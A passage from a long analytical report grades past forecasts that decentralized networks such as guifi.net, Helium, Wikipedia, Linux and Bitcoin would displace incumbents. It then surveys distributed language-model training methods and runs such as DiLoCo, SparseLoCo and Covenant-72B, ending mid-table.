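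guifi.net differs from Negroponte's pond in that much of it depends on a core of long-distance links between well-placed sites, with simple household nodes hanging off them. It also has more rules. Members accept a common licence, and a foundation set up in 2008 enforces it. Commercial providers may sell internet access over the network, but heavy users and providers must pay into a compensation system based on how much traffic they carry and how much they have invested. A member who breaks the rules can face expulsion. Gnutella had no way of measuring who gave and who took, and guifi.net built one.

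The network has also moved towards fibre and paid professionals. A public development agency, the foundation and four local providers set out to bring fibre to all 21 municipalities in the county of Garrotxa, where only the capital already had it. By 2018 they had invested €1.5 million of a planned €10 million. GISWatch reported that every euro of public money had attracted €12.7 of private money, and called guifi.net "irrefutable evidence" that a commons can build competitive infrastructure on a large scale.

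eXO's *Guifi.net*, a set of slides from about 2019 by a Barcelona association that belongs to the network, was gloomier. The number of volunteers was falling, and 90% of the professional providers were for-profit companies. eXO had about 90 subscribers. Its slides list 222 mesh nodes, with 74 in the largest group, and in some places it joined separate groups of radios over fibre from traditional telephone companies.

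Most guifi.net nodes are in Catalonia and the Valencian Community, which have a little over a quarter of Spain's people. Spain had about 15 million home and business broadband lines in 2018, so the two regions would have some 4 million, and guifi.net's 35,000 nodes are just under 1% of that. Broadband is the closer comparison because guifi.net mainly replaces home broadband, and one node can serve a whole household. Spain also had roughly 54 million mobile lines, which would mean about 14 million in the two regions, and the nodes are 0.25% of those. Guifi.net's share in Osona is probably much higher.

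Germany's Freifunk ("free radio") began in Berlin around 2002 as an attempt to build open Wi-Fi meshes across whole neighbourhoods. Its volunteers wrote mesh routing software that others still use. Until a change in the law in 2017, German courts could hold the owner of an open access point responsible for a stranger's illegal downloads, so many Freifunk groups sent their traffic through encrypted tunnels to servers run by the group or located abroad. By about 2018, some 400 local groups were running around 41,000 access points, in a country with more than 100 million mobile subscriptions. Many of the access points were too far apart to reach one another by radio and relied on their owners' ordinary internet lines.

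### Helium pays for coverage

Both community networks relied on people who wanted a connection or liked the cause, whereas Helium tried paying participants. Amir Haleem, a game designer, founded the company in 2013 with Shawn Fanning, a co-founder of Napster. It was running out of money when it turned to cryptocurrency in 2017, according to *Embattled Helium is attempting a second act as a crypto-powered mobile network* (Schwartz, 2022).

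The network that opened in 2019 was for small devices, such as air-quality monitors and keg trackers, that need to send only a few bytes at a time. Owners plugged hotspots into their home internet lines and earned a token called HNT. Hotspots sent test signals, and neighbouring hotspots reported receiving them. This "proof of coverage" earned tokens even if no customer's device was in range, much as Filecoin's lottery rewarded the owners of empty disks.

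Helium's HNT token was very effective at attracting hotspots. Schwartz interviewed Max Gold, who made about $16,000 in one month of early 2021 from a single hotspot in a high-rise. Buyers spent around $500 million on the devices and installed more than 90,000 in November 2021, the month HNT peaked at $54.88. By September 2022 the token had lost more than 90% of its value, and Gold's hotspot was earning about $10 a month.

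The network had attracted few customers. Over 30 days that autumn, devices using it generated $1,151.07 in data revenue. At that rate, data sales would take about 36,000 years to equal what people had paid for hotspots.

Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, told Schwartz that a network of volunteers' hotspots would always have patchy coverage and that companies would rather pay in ordinary money than in a token with a volatile price. Haleem replied that the network was still new, and that to succeed over ten years it would need "hundreds of millions of devices" around the world.

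Revenue allows a rough check of the test. The sensor network took in about $22,100 in the first quarter of 2026, more than six times the 2022 rate, according to Blockworks (2026), a crypto research firm whose quarterly reports on Helium include management's own commentary. Helium charges a thousandth of a cent for each 24-byte message, so that would pay for about 2.2 billion messages, or a million devices each sending one an hour. The estimate would be higher if devices reported less often, but it is far below hundreds of millions.

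### From selling phone plans to serving carriers

In 2022 Helium started a second network, for phones. Haleem admitted that its hotspots could never match cell towers and described them as a way to fill gaps indoors and in crowded places. Customers out of range would use T-Mobile's network. When the two companies announced the deal, the phone network's general manager, Boris Renski, told Blockworks, "We're not saying, 'Hey, we're launching Helium Mobile. Goodbye, Verizon.'"

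Helium made bolder claims in its marketing. Its review of 2025 says that older telephone companies are too slow and expensive to grow, and that Helium "replaces massive cell towers with Hotspots hosted by everyday people". It also promises that coverage will expand faster than centralized infrastructure. Yet the number of people and businesses running its phone hotspots rose by only 0.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.2% in the second.

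Helium Mobile, the company's phone service, launched nationwide in December 2023. Kubinec (2026) reported in *Andrew Yang's upstart cell phone business acquires Helium Mobile* that the service attracted almost 600,000 sign-ups, including people who later left, and was not profitable. In June 2026 Helium sold it to Noble Mobile, founded by the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. The US telecommunications regulator classes both companies as "virtual" operators, which sell service over networks that other companies own (FCC 2026). Even if all 600,000 had stayed, they would have made up about 0.1% of US wireless connections.

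Helium kept its offload business, which sells capacity to carriers. A carrier sets up its subscribers' phones to recognise Helium's Wi-Fi. When a phone comes within range, the hotspot checks with the carrier that the subscriber is genuine. The phone then connects without the user doing anything, and its data travels over the hotspot owner's internet line. The carrier pays by the gigabyte, and the owner receives tokens. This is in effect the easy, automatic permission the blogger had asked for in 2002, but a telephone company grants it.

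Helium's first test with a large US carrier began on 18 June 2024, according to DailyCoin's *Solana-Powered Helium Partners with Top U.S. Carriers to Offload Traffic* (2024). Helium later announced that AT&T's subscribers could use its Wi-Fi too. In the first quarter of 2026 the network carried 8,547.5 terabytes, up 55% from the previous quarter. Traffic offloaded from carriers made up 97% of this, and two carriers accounted for 99% of the offloaded traffic. Blockworks pointed to the risk of depending on so few customers.

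Helium's offload revenue was smaller than it looked. Blockworks put it at $3.56 million for the first quarter, enough to cover the $2.45 million of newly issued tokens. But that figure used the network's set price of about 50 cents per gigabyte, which was higher than the price in carriers' contracts. Blockworks' *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026) shows that daily revenue fell by about 80% after Helium cut the set price to about 10 cents in June to match the contracts. At 10 cents, first-quarter offload would have brought in around $830,000, about a third of the value of the new tokens.

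In July the token holders voted to end proof of coverage and to pay hotspot owners for the data their hotspots carry. The same proposal lets Helium create about 141 million more tokens over three years to fund operations and growth, adding to the 182 million then in circulation. In June, The Defiant reported that HNT was trading at about 51 cents, 99% below its peak.

### Helium's share of US mobile data

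Americans used 159.3 trillion megabytes of wireless data in 2025, according to *Americans Used More Wireless Data in 2025 than in the Entire 4G Decade* (2026) from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. That is 159.3 million terabytes, or about 39.8 million per quarter and 436,000 per day.

| Period | Helium's traffic (terabytes) | Relative to US mobile data in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 15,720 | 0.010% |
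| First quarter of 2026 | 8,547.5 | 0.021% |
| One day in May 2026 | 128 | 0.029% |
| One day later in 2026 | 49 | 0.011% |

The three figures for 2026 slightly overstate Helium's relative size, because the country's mobile data use had been growing by 20% a year and Helium's total includes some traffic in Mexico. Counting users makes Helium look larger still. About 2.9 million people a day connected to it in the second quarter of 2026, equal to roughly 0.5% of the 600 million US wireless connections, but each moved only about 38 megabytes a day through it, while the average US connection used more than 700. People's phones seem to connect to Helium briefly, in a shop or at a festival, and use other networks for the rest of the day.

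The last row of the table reflects the end of a pilot that carried a US carrier's traffic. In *Industrial Shifts Aren’t Linear*, Mario Di Dio, who had succeeded Haleem as chief executive, warned that the pilot was about to disconnect and that the number of users would drop. He blamed telecom executives who still regarded Wi-Fi as second-rate. Helium's home page has since listed more than 1 million daily users and 49 terabytes of traffic a day, about 60% less traffic than in May.

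Di Dio compared carriers' doubts to the early doubts about cloud computing, and he may be right, since Wi-Fi is cheap and mobile networks struggle indoors. Even after the drop, Helium was carrying about twice as much traffic as in June 2025. *Helium moves up market* (Fellah, November 2026) describes the company pitching carriers a combination of offload and live controls over connection quality. That may address the executives' complaint, but the carriers would still control the relationship with customers.

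### Grading the forecasts

Negroponte was right that Wi-Fi would spread almost everywhere, that people would buy and run their own access points without a licence, and that strangers would share them. By most estimates, Wi-Fi now carries more phone data than mobile networks do.

He was wrong about who would run the system. The world had about 1.2 billion mobile subscriptions in 2002 and has around 9 billion now, nearly all of them sold by large companies. US carriers invested almost $30 billion in their networks in 2025, and nearly 16 million Americans subscribe to the carriers' 5G home broadband. The telephone companies did recover, partly by selling the wireless home connections he expected neighbours to provide for one another.

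The mesh and community networks therefore get the grade "niche". guifi.net has lasted more than twenty years and reached places that the operators had neglected, but it has well under 1% of its region's connections. Established companies also absorbed a good deal of the networks' ideas and technology. Britain's BT began letting customers share their home Wi-Fi with one another in 2007, and the US cable company Comcast later turned millions of customers' routers into public hotspots. Two of the researchers behind Roofnet founded Meraki, which at first sold cheap mesh radios to communities and then moved to office networks. Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment, bought it in 2012 for $1.2 billion.

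Lippman and Reed also suggested, more modestly, that cheap relays could extend existing networks into lifts and basements that towers can't reach, so the new technology might support the old businesses as well as threaten them. Helium's offload service fits that description well.

Helium fits both "niche" and "absorption". Thousands of people and businesses own its hotspots, so it passes Shirky's test, and it is useful to the carriers that pay for it. But it has stopped selling phone service itself, and its traffic can fall by more than half when one arrangement with a carrier ends. Its sensor network is also a niche, although Haleem's ten-year period, counted from the 2019 launch, does not end until 2029.

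## In which cases did the decentralized side win?

The decentralized side won with the internet and open-source software, which are both among Brukhman's precedents, and with Wikipedia. File sharing, volunteer computing, blockchain storage and community wireless all fell short of their promoters' forecasts, but considering only those failures would make any new forecast look hopeless. Bitcoin is a mixed case, because it attracted a huge amount of hardware without replacing banks or payment companies.

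Of the three winners, only the internet meets Shirky's test, because its equipment has many owners. The people who built Wikipedia and Linux contributed writing and code rather than equipment.

### The internet against the telephone companies and AOL

In the 1970s, IBM and several of Europe's telephone monopolies were planning their own data networks. They and the internet's designers agreed on packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks, but disagreed about who should keep track of the blocks. The telephone engineers wanted "virtual circuits", in which the network sets up and manages a path for each connection, much like a phone call. The internet's designers preferred "datagrams", which are blocks that travel separately. The computers at each end put the blocks in order and ask again for any that go missing. With datagrams, the network's owner only carries data, and other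 people can invent new services without the owner's help.

Official forecasts in the 1980s favoured Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) over the internet's protocols. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* describes it as a set of standards that committees of computer and telephone companies wrote to let all kinds of computers communicate. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move to OSI from the internet's protocols, which the department had funded. In 1988 the Department of Commerce ordered that, after August 1990, federal agencies buy only computers that used OSI.

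OSI's committees were open to every interested party, and they argued over details as small as "you will comply" versus "you should comply". Manufacturers also had to buy paper copies of the standards. The internet's protocols already worked and cost nothing to use. An IBM engineer in France described them as "free, available, you just have to load it". By the mid-1990s, the internet's protocols were the normal way to connect computers.

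The best-known sceptic at that point was Robert Metcalfe, who had developed Ethernet, the standard technology for office networks. Elon University's database of early internet predictions records his December 1995 forecast that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". He measured collapse in "gigalapses", each a single outage in which users lose a billion hours. In the largest outage of 1996, at AOL, users lost 118 million hours, about 12% of a gigalapse. Because the forecast had a date and a number, everyone could agree that it had failed. In April 1997 Metcalfe ate the column containing the forecast in front of about 1,000 people. In *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), he admitted that he had been wrong but insisted that the internet had been lucky.

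Other forecasters expected the internet to kill closed online services such as AOL and CompuServe, whose subscribers dialled into the company's own computers. According to Elon University, Mary Modahl of the research firm Forrester said in 1995 that these services were all "on a march to extinction". Marc Andreessen, whose company Netscape sold web browsers, made a similar forecast that year. Steve Steinberg of *Wired* disagreed in a January 1995 article quoted by Elon University. He called the predicted death of online services the latest version of a recurring American dream that "new inventions will empower the individual more than the corporation". He expected few people to make or watch amateur media, and thought the internet would always be much harder to use than an online service.

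Modahl's forecast looked wrong for years. In 1999 the writer Evan Schwartz put the predictions of AOL's death among the five worst of the internet age. Fortune (2014) reported that AOL once had as many as 35 million subscribers, and that dial-up and the services sold with it still earned most of the company's profits nineteen years after the forecast. AOL had survived by selling access to the internet, which was supposed to kill it. It shut its dial-up service in September 2025, when few customers were left. *After 30 years, AOL is pulling the plug on its dial-up internet* (Morris, 2025) cites census data showing that only about 160,000 Americans still used dial-up in 2023.

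The internet more clearly displaced the telephone companies' data networks and the closed online services. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 (ITU, 2026). France's Minitel, the most successful of the telephone companies' online services, closed in 2012.

Some forecasters went further and expected the telephone companies themselves to disappear. David Isenberg, then a researcher at AT&T, argued in 1997 that the internet was overtaking their expensive "intelligent" networks because it did nothing except deliver data. The Wall Street Journal Europe (1997) reported that he compared the companies to merchants who responded to the steamship by building faster sailing ships. In 2003, IEEE Spectrum's *The End of the Middle* predicted that the telephone companies "will fail or become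 unrecognizable" because they depended on income from voice calls. Calls did stop being their main business, but the companies made up for the lost income by selling internet access. Even in the clearest win for the decentralized side, forecasters overestimated how much of the incumbents' business would disappear.

Control of the internet also became more concentrated. A small number of networks send most of its traffic, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have about 60% of the market for rented cloud computing. Steinberg was wrong about amateur media, as YouTube's success shows, but his doubt about the recurring dream of decentralization has held up better, because Google and Facebook each reach far more people than AOL ever did.

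### Wikipedia against Britannica and Encarta

In July 2004, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told readers of the technology site Slashdot that he would consider *Encyclopaedia Britannica* a competitor, "except that I think they will be crushed out of existence within ..." (*Wikipedia Founder Jimmy Wales Responds*). He argued that people stay with Microsoft's software because they have learned to use it and need to share files with others who have it, but that readers of an encyclopedia can switch whenever they like.

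That November, Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of Britannica, questioned in *The Faith-Based Encyclopedia* (McHenry, 2004) whether Wikipedia articles improve when anyone can edit them. He checked the entry on Alexander Hamilton, whose year of birth historians dispute. It gave 1755 without mentioning the dispute, but other passages used ages that fit 1757. Earlier versions had been consistent, so more than 150 edits had made the article worse. McHenry compared Wikipedia's readers to visitors to a public restroom, who cannot know "who has used the facilities before" them.

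The New Atlantis reported that Wikipedia's editors corrected the Hamilton article soon afterwards. It also cited an IBM group's finding that editors repaired vandalism within five minutes on average. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 pairs of science articles without telling them the source. They found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Time described the two as roughly equal, and Britannica disputed *Nature*'s result.

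Wales's deadline fell in July 2009. That January, the research firm Hitwise estimated that Wikipedia received 97% of Americans' visits to online encyclopedias, while Microsoft's Encarta received just over 1% and Britannica received less. Microsoft closed Encarta later that year. Wales was right that readers would choose Wikipedia over Britannica, but the company survived and is still an online and educational publisher, though it stopped printing in 2012.

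Wikipedia's grade is "displacement", although it did not cause all of Britannica's decline. Sales of the printed set fell from 120,000 in 1990 to about 40,000 in 1996, five years before Wikipedia launched, because families were buying computers, often with Encarta included.

Wikipedia was never decentralized in Shirky's sense. In 2004 Wales still paid its hosting bills, and donations bought the servers. A single non-profit foundation now runs them. McHenry had already noticed a hierarchy of administrators, "bureaucrats" and stewards, with an arbitration committee and Wales above them. The researchers Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found that about 1% of editors had written roughly 77% of the content in its first ten years, a more uneven split than Adar and Huberman found on Gnutella.

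### Linux against proprietary Unix

Unix is an operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie created at Bell Labs around 1970. By the 1990s Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others each sold their own version, usually with their own expensive machines. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, began Linux in 1991. It works much like Unix but is free, and thousands of programmers have improved it over the internet.

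The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known forecast in favour of open-source software in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He thought it might win, though he gave no date, because companies that kept their code secret could not match the skilled time that a large community could spend on a problem.

Thompson himself was sceptical of Linux. In May 1999, The Register's *Unix creator lambasts Linux* quoted him as saying, "I don't think it will be very successful in the long run." According to the longer extract in Webster (1999), in *IEEE Computer*, he had read the code and found that its quality varied drastically because "a whole bunch of random people" had contributed. He thought Linux even less reliable than Microsoft's software, and said that outside the world of PCs "it just won't hold up". Raymond wrote to ask what he had meant. In his reply, which Raymond passed on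 in *Ken Thompson clarifies matters*, Thompson explained that he had been referring to the enthusiasm in the press and had not intended to write off Linux itself.

Thompson had the outcome almost backwards. Linux runs only about 4% of desktop PCs but dominates almost everywhere else. Nearly all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers ran versions of Unix in the late 1990s, and since November 2017 all 500 have run Linux. Android, which is built on Linux, runs about 70% of smartphones. Sun was struggling when Oracle bought it in 2010, and Hewlett-Packard's successor ended standard support for its Unix in 2025. Apple's macOS, which is certified as Unix, is the large exception to the decline of commercial Unix.

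Linux therefore counts as displacement of proprietary Unix, with a good deal of absorption. Paid employees do most of the work on it. In 2017 the Linux Foundation attributed about 8% of changes to developers known to be unpaid. IBM, which still sells its own Unix, paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, the leading Linux company. Torvalds has the final say over the main version, and Google decides what goes into Android. But anyone who dislikes their decisions may copy the code and start a separate version, which limits their power.

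### Bitcoin's hardware and its users

Bitcoin's inventor, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed it in 2008 as a way to pay someone online without a bank. In February 2010 Nakamoto was sure that in twenty years it would have either a very large number of transactions or none. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter and of the payments company Square, told The Times in March 2018 that Bitcoin would become the world's single currency, "probably over ten years". Square sold bitcoins to its customers, so he had a stake in the forecast. Some sceptics also made poor forecasts. In December 2013 the finance academic Mark T. Williams predicted a price below $10 by the middle of 2014. In October 2026 the price was above $80,000.

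Bitcoin miners maintain its ledger by running machines that guess numbers at random. About every ten minutes, one machine finds a winning number, adds a block of transactions to the ledger and collects new bitcoins. Each machine guesses on its own and exchanges almost no data, so slow connections hardly matter. If more machines join, the network makes the guessing harder so that blocks still come about ten minutes apart.

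Bitcoin miners made more than 10^21 guesses per second in the week to 22 October 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). Epoch AI, which uses Bitcoin as one of its upper limits for internet-wide training, estimated the cost of mining capacity from a mining company's figures. Efficient machines making 10^18 guesses per second cost about $19 million and need 15 megawatts of power, which takes another $11 million of electrical equipment and buildings. At those rates, a new network making 10^21 guesses per second would cost about $30 billion and need 15 gigawatts, though miners may have paid more or less for the existing one.

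All this equipment protects the ledger from attackers but does not let Bitcoin handle more payments. A block holds around 4,000 ordinary transactions, so the limit is about seven per second however many machines join. Bitcoin handled roughly half a million transactions a day in 2024, while Visa processed about 640 million. One Bitcoin transaction can combine several payments, and some payments bypass the ledger, but neither comes close to explaining the more than thousandfold gap.

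Most miners also depend on a few companies. A typical new machine makes 2 × 10^14 guesses per second, about one in five million of the total, and would win a block roughly once in 90 years. Miners therefore join pools, which share out the winnings in proportion to the work that each member does. In most pools the operator decides which transactions go into a block. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* gave these shares in about early October 2026:

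| Pool | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 7.0% |
| All others | 19.2% |

The two largest Bitcoin mining pools together produce 48% of blocks. With more than half, they could refuse other people's transactions or reverse recent payments. Concentration has changed little since *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) put the top two pools at 49% and the top five at about 79%. The top five now have 81%. *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Binance would close its pool in November, but that pool had only 0.6% of blocks, so its closure matters little.

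Bitcoin miners can leave a pool more easily than customers can leave a cloud company. When the pool GHash.io reached about half of Bitcoin's mining power in 2014, many of its members moved elsewhere, and it promised to stay below 40%. But few home computers take part any more, because specialised machines in large warehouses do nearly all the mining.

Bitcoin's grade against banks and card networks is "niche", with some absorption, since BlackRock and other large financial companies now sell funds that hold it. The grade is provisional because Dorsey's forecast runs until 2028 and Nakamoto's until 2030. Investors who never wanted a payment system may reasonably think the grade unfair, because all existing bitcoins are worth about $1.7 trillion.

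### Does free copying explain the wins?

The decentralized networks that won shared protocols, articles and code, which cost almost nothing to copy. Most of the others pooled processors, disks and radios, which have limited capacity. For example, an hour of a processor's time can serve only one job.

This difference affects what happens when people leave. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each give 100 hours a year, either of computer time or of writing, and all quit after five years. The computing network stops at once, but the encyclopedia still contains 500,000 hours of work, although it slowly goes out of date. Folding@home lost nearly all of its pandemic surge in computing power when volunteers left.

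Free copying also makes free riders harmless and removes an incumbent's advantage of scale. Almost everyone who reads Wikipedia writes nothing, but each reader uses only a little server time. Amazon can buy disks for less than a household can, but no company can sell an operating system for less than Linux, which is free.

Wales's point about switching helps to explain where the winners stopped. Companies could move programs from Unix to Linux fairly easily because the two work alike. Windows programs generally would not run on Linux, and Windows kept the desktop. Even so, free copying and easy switching leave several cases unexplained:

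- Songs cost nothing to copy, and users could switch to Napster in minutes, but the record companies survived. They owned the songs and could sue, whereas Wikipedia's and Linux's contributors gave away their own work.
- The internet is made of cables and routers as well as protocols. Thousands of organisations bought this equipment and connected it, so independent owners of physical resources can win. They mostly did so to serve their own paying customers, an incentive that Filecoin's providers largely lacked.
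- Bitcoin gathered far more hardware than any volunteer project, so a scarce physical resource does not keep a network small if the rewards are high enough.
- Many projects with free designs went nowhere. According to McHenry, volunteers who planned an online encyclopedia called the Interpedia around 1993 discussed it at length and never wrote it. Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor, had 23 finished articles when it closed.

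The winners also had central support. The Defense Department's research agency paid for the development of the internet's protocols, and from 1 January 1983 it required its contractors to use them to stay connected. Free copying looks like a real advantage, but once the results are known, it is easy to find a rule that separates a few wins from a few failures. A fair test would have to include all the abandoned free projects, which would considerably lower the success rate of free designs.

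### Every forecast and its grade

File sharing and wireless each produced two forecasts, so the four earlier cases fill six rows. The last four rows are the added cases.

| Forecast | Who and when | Grade | Number behind the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing would end the record companies | Moglen, 2001 | Closure for the leading services, niche for file sharing | Record companies' revenue reached $29.6 billion in 2024 |
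| Peer-to-peer delivery might do to Akamai what trucks did to railroads | Kan, 2002 | Niche, absorption | 3% of download traffic in 2018 |
| Public computing's lead over supercomputers would grow | *HEP@Home*, 2004 | Niche, some absorption; closure for the start-ups | Folding@home has about a thousandth of the top 500 machines' speed |
| Storj could become the biggest cloud storage network | Wilkinson, 2014 | Niche, slight absorption | Filecoin, which stores far more than Storj, holds well under 1% as much as Amazon's S3 |
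| Wi-Fi owners would replace telephone companies | Negroponte, 2002 | Niche, absorption | guifi.net has just under 1% of its region's broadband lines |
| Hotspots would replace cell towers | Helium, review of 2025 | Niche, absorption | About 0.02% of US mobile data in early 2026 |
| Closed online services would die out | Modahl, 1995 | Displacement | AOL's dial-up went from as many as 35 million subscribers to closure |
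| Wikipedia would crush Britannica within five years | Wales, 2004 | Displacement | 97% of US visits to online encyclopedias in January 2009 |
| Open-source software might triumph over closed | Raymond, 1997 | Displacement of Unix, absorption | All 500 of the fastest supercomputers |
| Bitcoin would become the world's single currency | Dorsey, 2018 | Niche so far, some absorption | Less than 0.1% as many transactions as Visa |

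Three of the ten forecasts ended in displacement, or none of six without the added cases. Excluding Wikipedia and Linux, whose contributors did not pool equipment, leaves one of eight. The three wins were included because they were already known to be wins, so 30% does not estimate how often such forecasts come true. The zero is no better an estimate, because it comes from only six forecasts.

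## What has distributed training achieved so far?

Several groups have trained language models on machines belonging to many owners, so there are now results to compare with Brukhman's forecast. Covenant-72B, the largest internet-wide run with published figures, finished in March 2026 and produced a model about as good as one Meta released in 2023.

### Why training needs constant communication

The simplest way to train one model on many machines is data parallelism, in which each machine has a full copy of the model and a different batch of text. After each batch, the machines average their adjustments and all apply the result, so the copies stay identical. Without this exchange, each machine would train a separate model on only its own share of the text.

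Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years counts only the time spent on this exchange. It uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters:

- DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion text tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At 63 million text tokens per batch, that makes about 235,000 updates.
- For each update, a machine must send and receive one 32-bit number per parameter. That is 2 × 671 billion × 32, or about 43 trillion bits, which takes eight days at 60 megabits per second.
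- At eight days each, 235,000 updates take more than 5,000 years.

By the same arithmetic, a home connection would take ten minutes to synchronise a model of only about 600 million parameters, and it would have to do so after every batch.

### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each machine train alone for many batches before exchanging anything. The machine then sends the total change in each parameter, which takes up no more space than the adjustments from a single batch. According to Epoch AI, the researchers could leave up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut 5,000 years of traffic to about ten.

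Other methods make each exchange smaller. Quantization rounds the numbers so that each takes fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of them. SparseLoCo combines both with DiLoCo's long gaps between exchanges. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how they used it. Each round works like this:

1. Every participant starts from the same model, trains it on 30 batches and records how far each parameter has moved.
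2. The participant's software adds 95% of any movement left unsent after the previous round.
3. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picks the 64 largest changes in each block.
4. It sends each of these with 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position in the block. It keeps the remainder for the next round.
5. Participants download one another's changes, average them and update the shared model.

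At 32 bits per number, a full block takes 131,072 bits. The 64 selected changes take 64 × 14 = 896 bits, which is 146 times less. Exchanging them only once every 30 batches brings the total reduction in traffic to a factor of about 4,400. In the DeepSeek example, that would leave a little over a year of traffic.

The method sends fewer than 2% of the changes in each round, so it depends on carrying the rest forward. This way, small but steady changes arrive late instead of being lost. If a parameter moves by 1 unit in every round, too little to be among the 64 largest changes in its block, the unsent amount is 1 after the first round, 1.95 after the second and 2.85 after the third. It keeps growing until it is large enough to send.

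SparseLoCo still needs a fast connection to train a large model. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each participant's compressed changes come to about 2 gigabytes, so in a group of 20 each participant has to download about 37 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds on average, which implies a download speed of about 4 gigabits per second, and few homes have a connection that fast. They give a limit of 500 megabits per second for each "node", which probably means each of a participant's eight chips, since eight times 500 megabits is 4 gigabits.

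Even so, Covenant-72B's exchanges took much less time than those in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect. INTELLECT-1's machines calculated for 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes synchronising a model one-seventh the size, so they were busy about 82% of the time. Covenant-72B's machines calculated for 20 minutes between exchanges and were busy about 94.5% of the time.

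### Splitting the layers between machines

With data parallelism, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis avoids this by dividing the model's layers among machines, a method called pipeline parallelism. A language model is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one before. The first machine runs some text through the bottom layers and sends the results, called activations, to the machine that holds the next layers. The last machine compares the model's predictions with the real text, and the corrections pass back through the machines in reverse order.

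Each participant needs only enough memory for a few layers, so a gaming PC can help train a model too large to fit on it. But the machines have to exchange data for every small group of passages, instead of once every 30 batches.

Pluralis reduced this traffic about a hundredfold by training the model to compress the activations into far fewer numbers before sending them. Orion-100B, an experiment by the company Macrocosmos, used a similar method. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that each transfer shrank from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At the machines' median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, that cuts the transfer time from 1.3 seconds to 0.02.

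Pipeline parallelism becomes more efficient as models grow. According to Epoch AI, doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the activations to send but quadruples the computation, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis copes with unreliable machines. The system divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each stage. Separate programs, which need no graphics chip, sent each batch of passages through one machine per stage, giving faster machines more work and skipping any that had failed. Machines holding the same stage periodically averaged a small fraction of their parameters in the background, so none had to stop and wait.

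No participant ever holds the complete model, so nobody can simply copy it and leave. Pluralis hopes this will let contributors own a model together and earn money from it. Releasing open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, would give up that advantage.

### Reinforcement learning with outside machines

Reinforcement learning usually comes after a model has learned from text. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. A machine needs a copy of the model to generate attempts but no data from other machines, so the attempts can be divided among machines almost as easily as SETI@home's radio recordings. Generating the attempts also takes more chip time than learning from them, so outside machines can do most of the computing.

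Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025. More than 800 outside machines generated attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model, and a smaller group of machines scored the attempts and updated the model. Outside machines in this kind of system can work with a copy that is a few updates old, so they can keep calculating while they download the next version.

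Prime Intellect also discarded groups of attempts with identical scores, since the model can't learn from comparing them. It therefore had to generate even more attempts, and the outside machines used four times as much compute as the ones doing the training.

INTELLECT-2 provides little evidence about training a model from scratch, because it started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained. Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-3, was larger but centralized. Epoch AI still thinks INTELLECT-2's success paves the way for larger decentralized runs of the same type.

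### The cost in quality

DiLoCo loses more quality as machines join, because each copy drifts in its own direction between exchanges. Epoch AI cites tests from 2025 in which going from one machine to eight did as much damage as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same damage, the extra compute needed to make up for it would grow as follows:

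| Machines (or groups that train as one) | Compute needed for the same quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times |
| 512 | 3.4 times |
| 10,000 | about 6 times |

Only the first two rows are based on measurements. Epoch AI calls its estimate for 10,000 machines naive, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If the estimate is roughly right, a large network would lose a good deal of its extra computing power but could still train a better model than a small one. Cruz argues that the benefit of adding machines shrinks after a couple of dozen, although Macrocosmos is developing the rival method of splitting the layers.

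In Pluralis's tests of pipeline parallelism on models of about one billion parameters, training worked well even when some machines were ten times faster than others, but got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed their part of an averaging round. It recovered once the system removed the machines that kept failing.

### Four runs compared

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each text token. Roughly two of these go to predicting the text and four to working out how to adjust the parameters. The table applies this formula to the four main runs.

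| Run and organiser | Parameters | Text tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants; up to 14 machines with eight H100 chips each |
| Consilience (first run), Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open to anyone with at least eight B200 chips; 70 or more took part |
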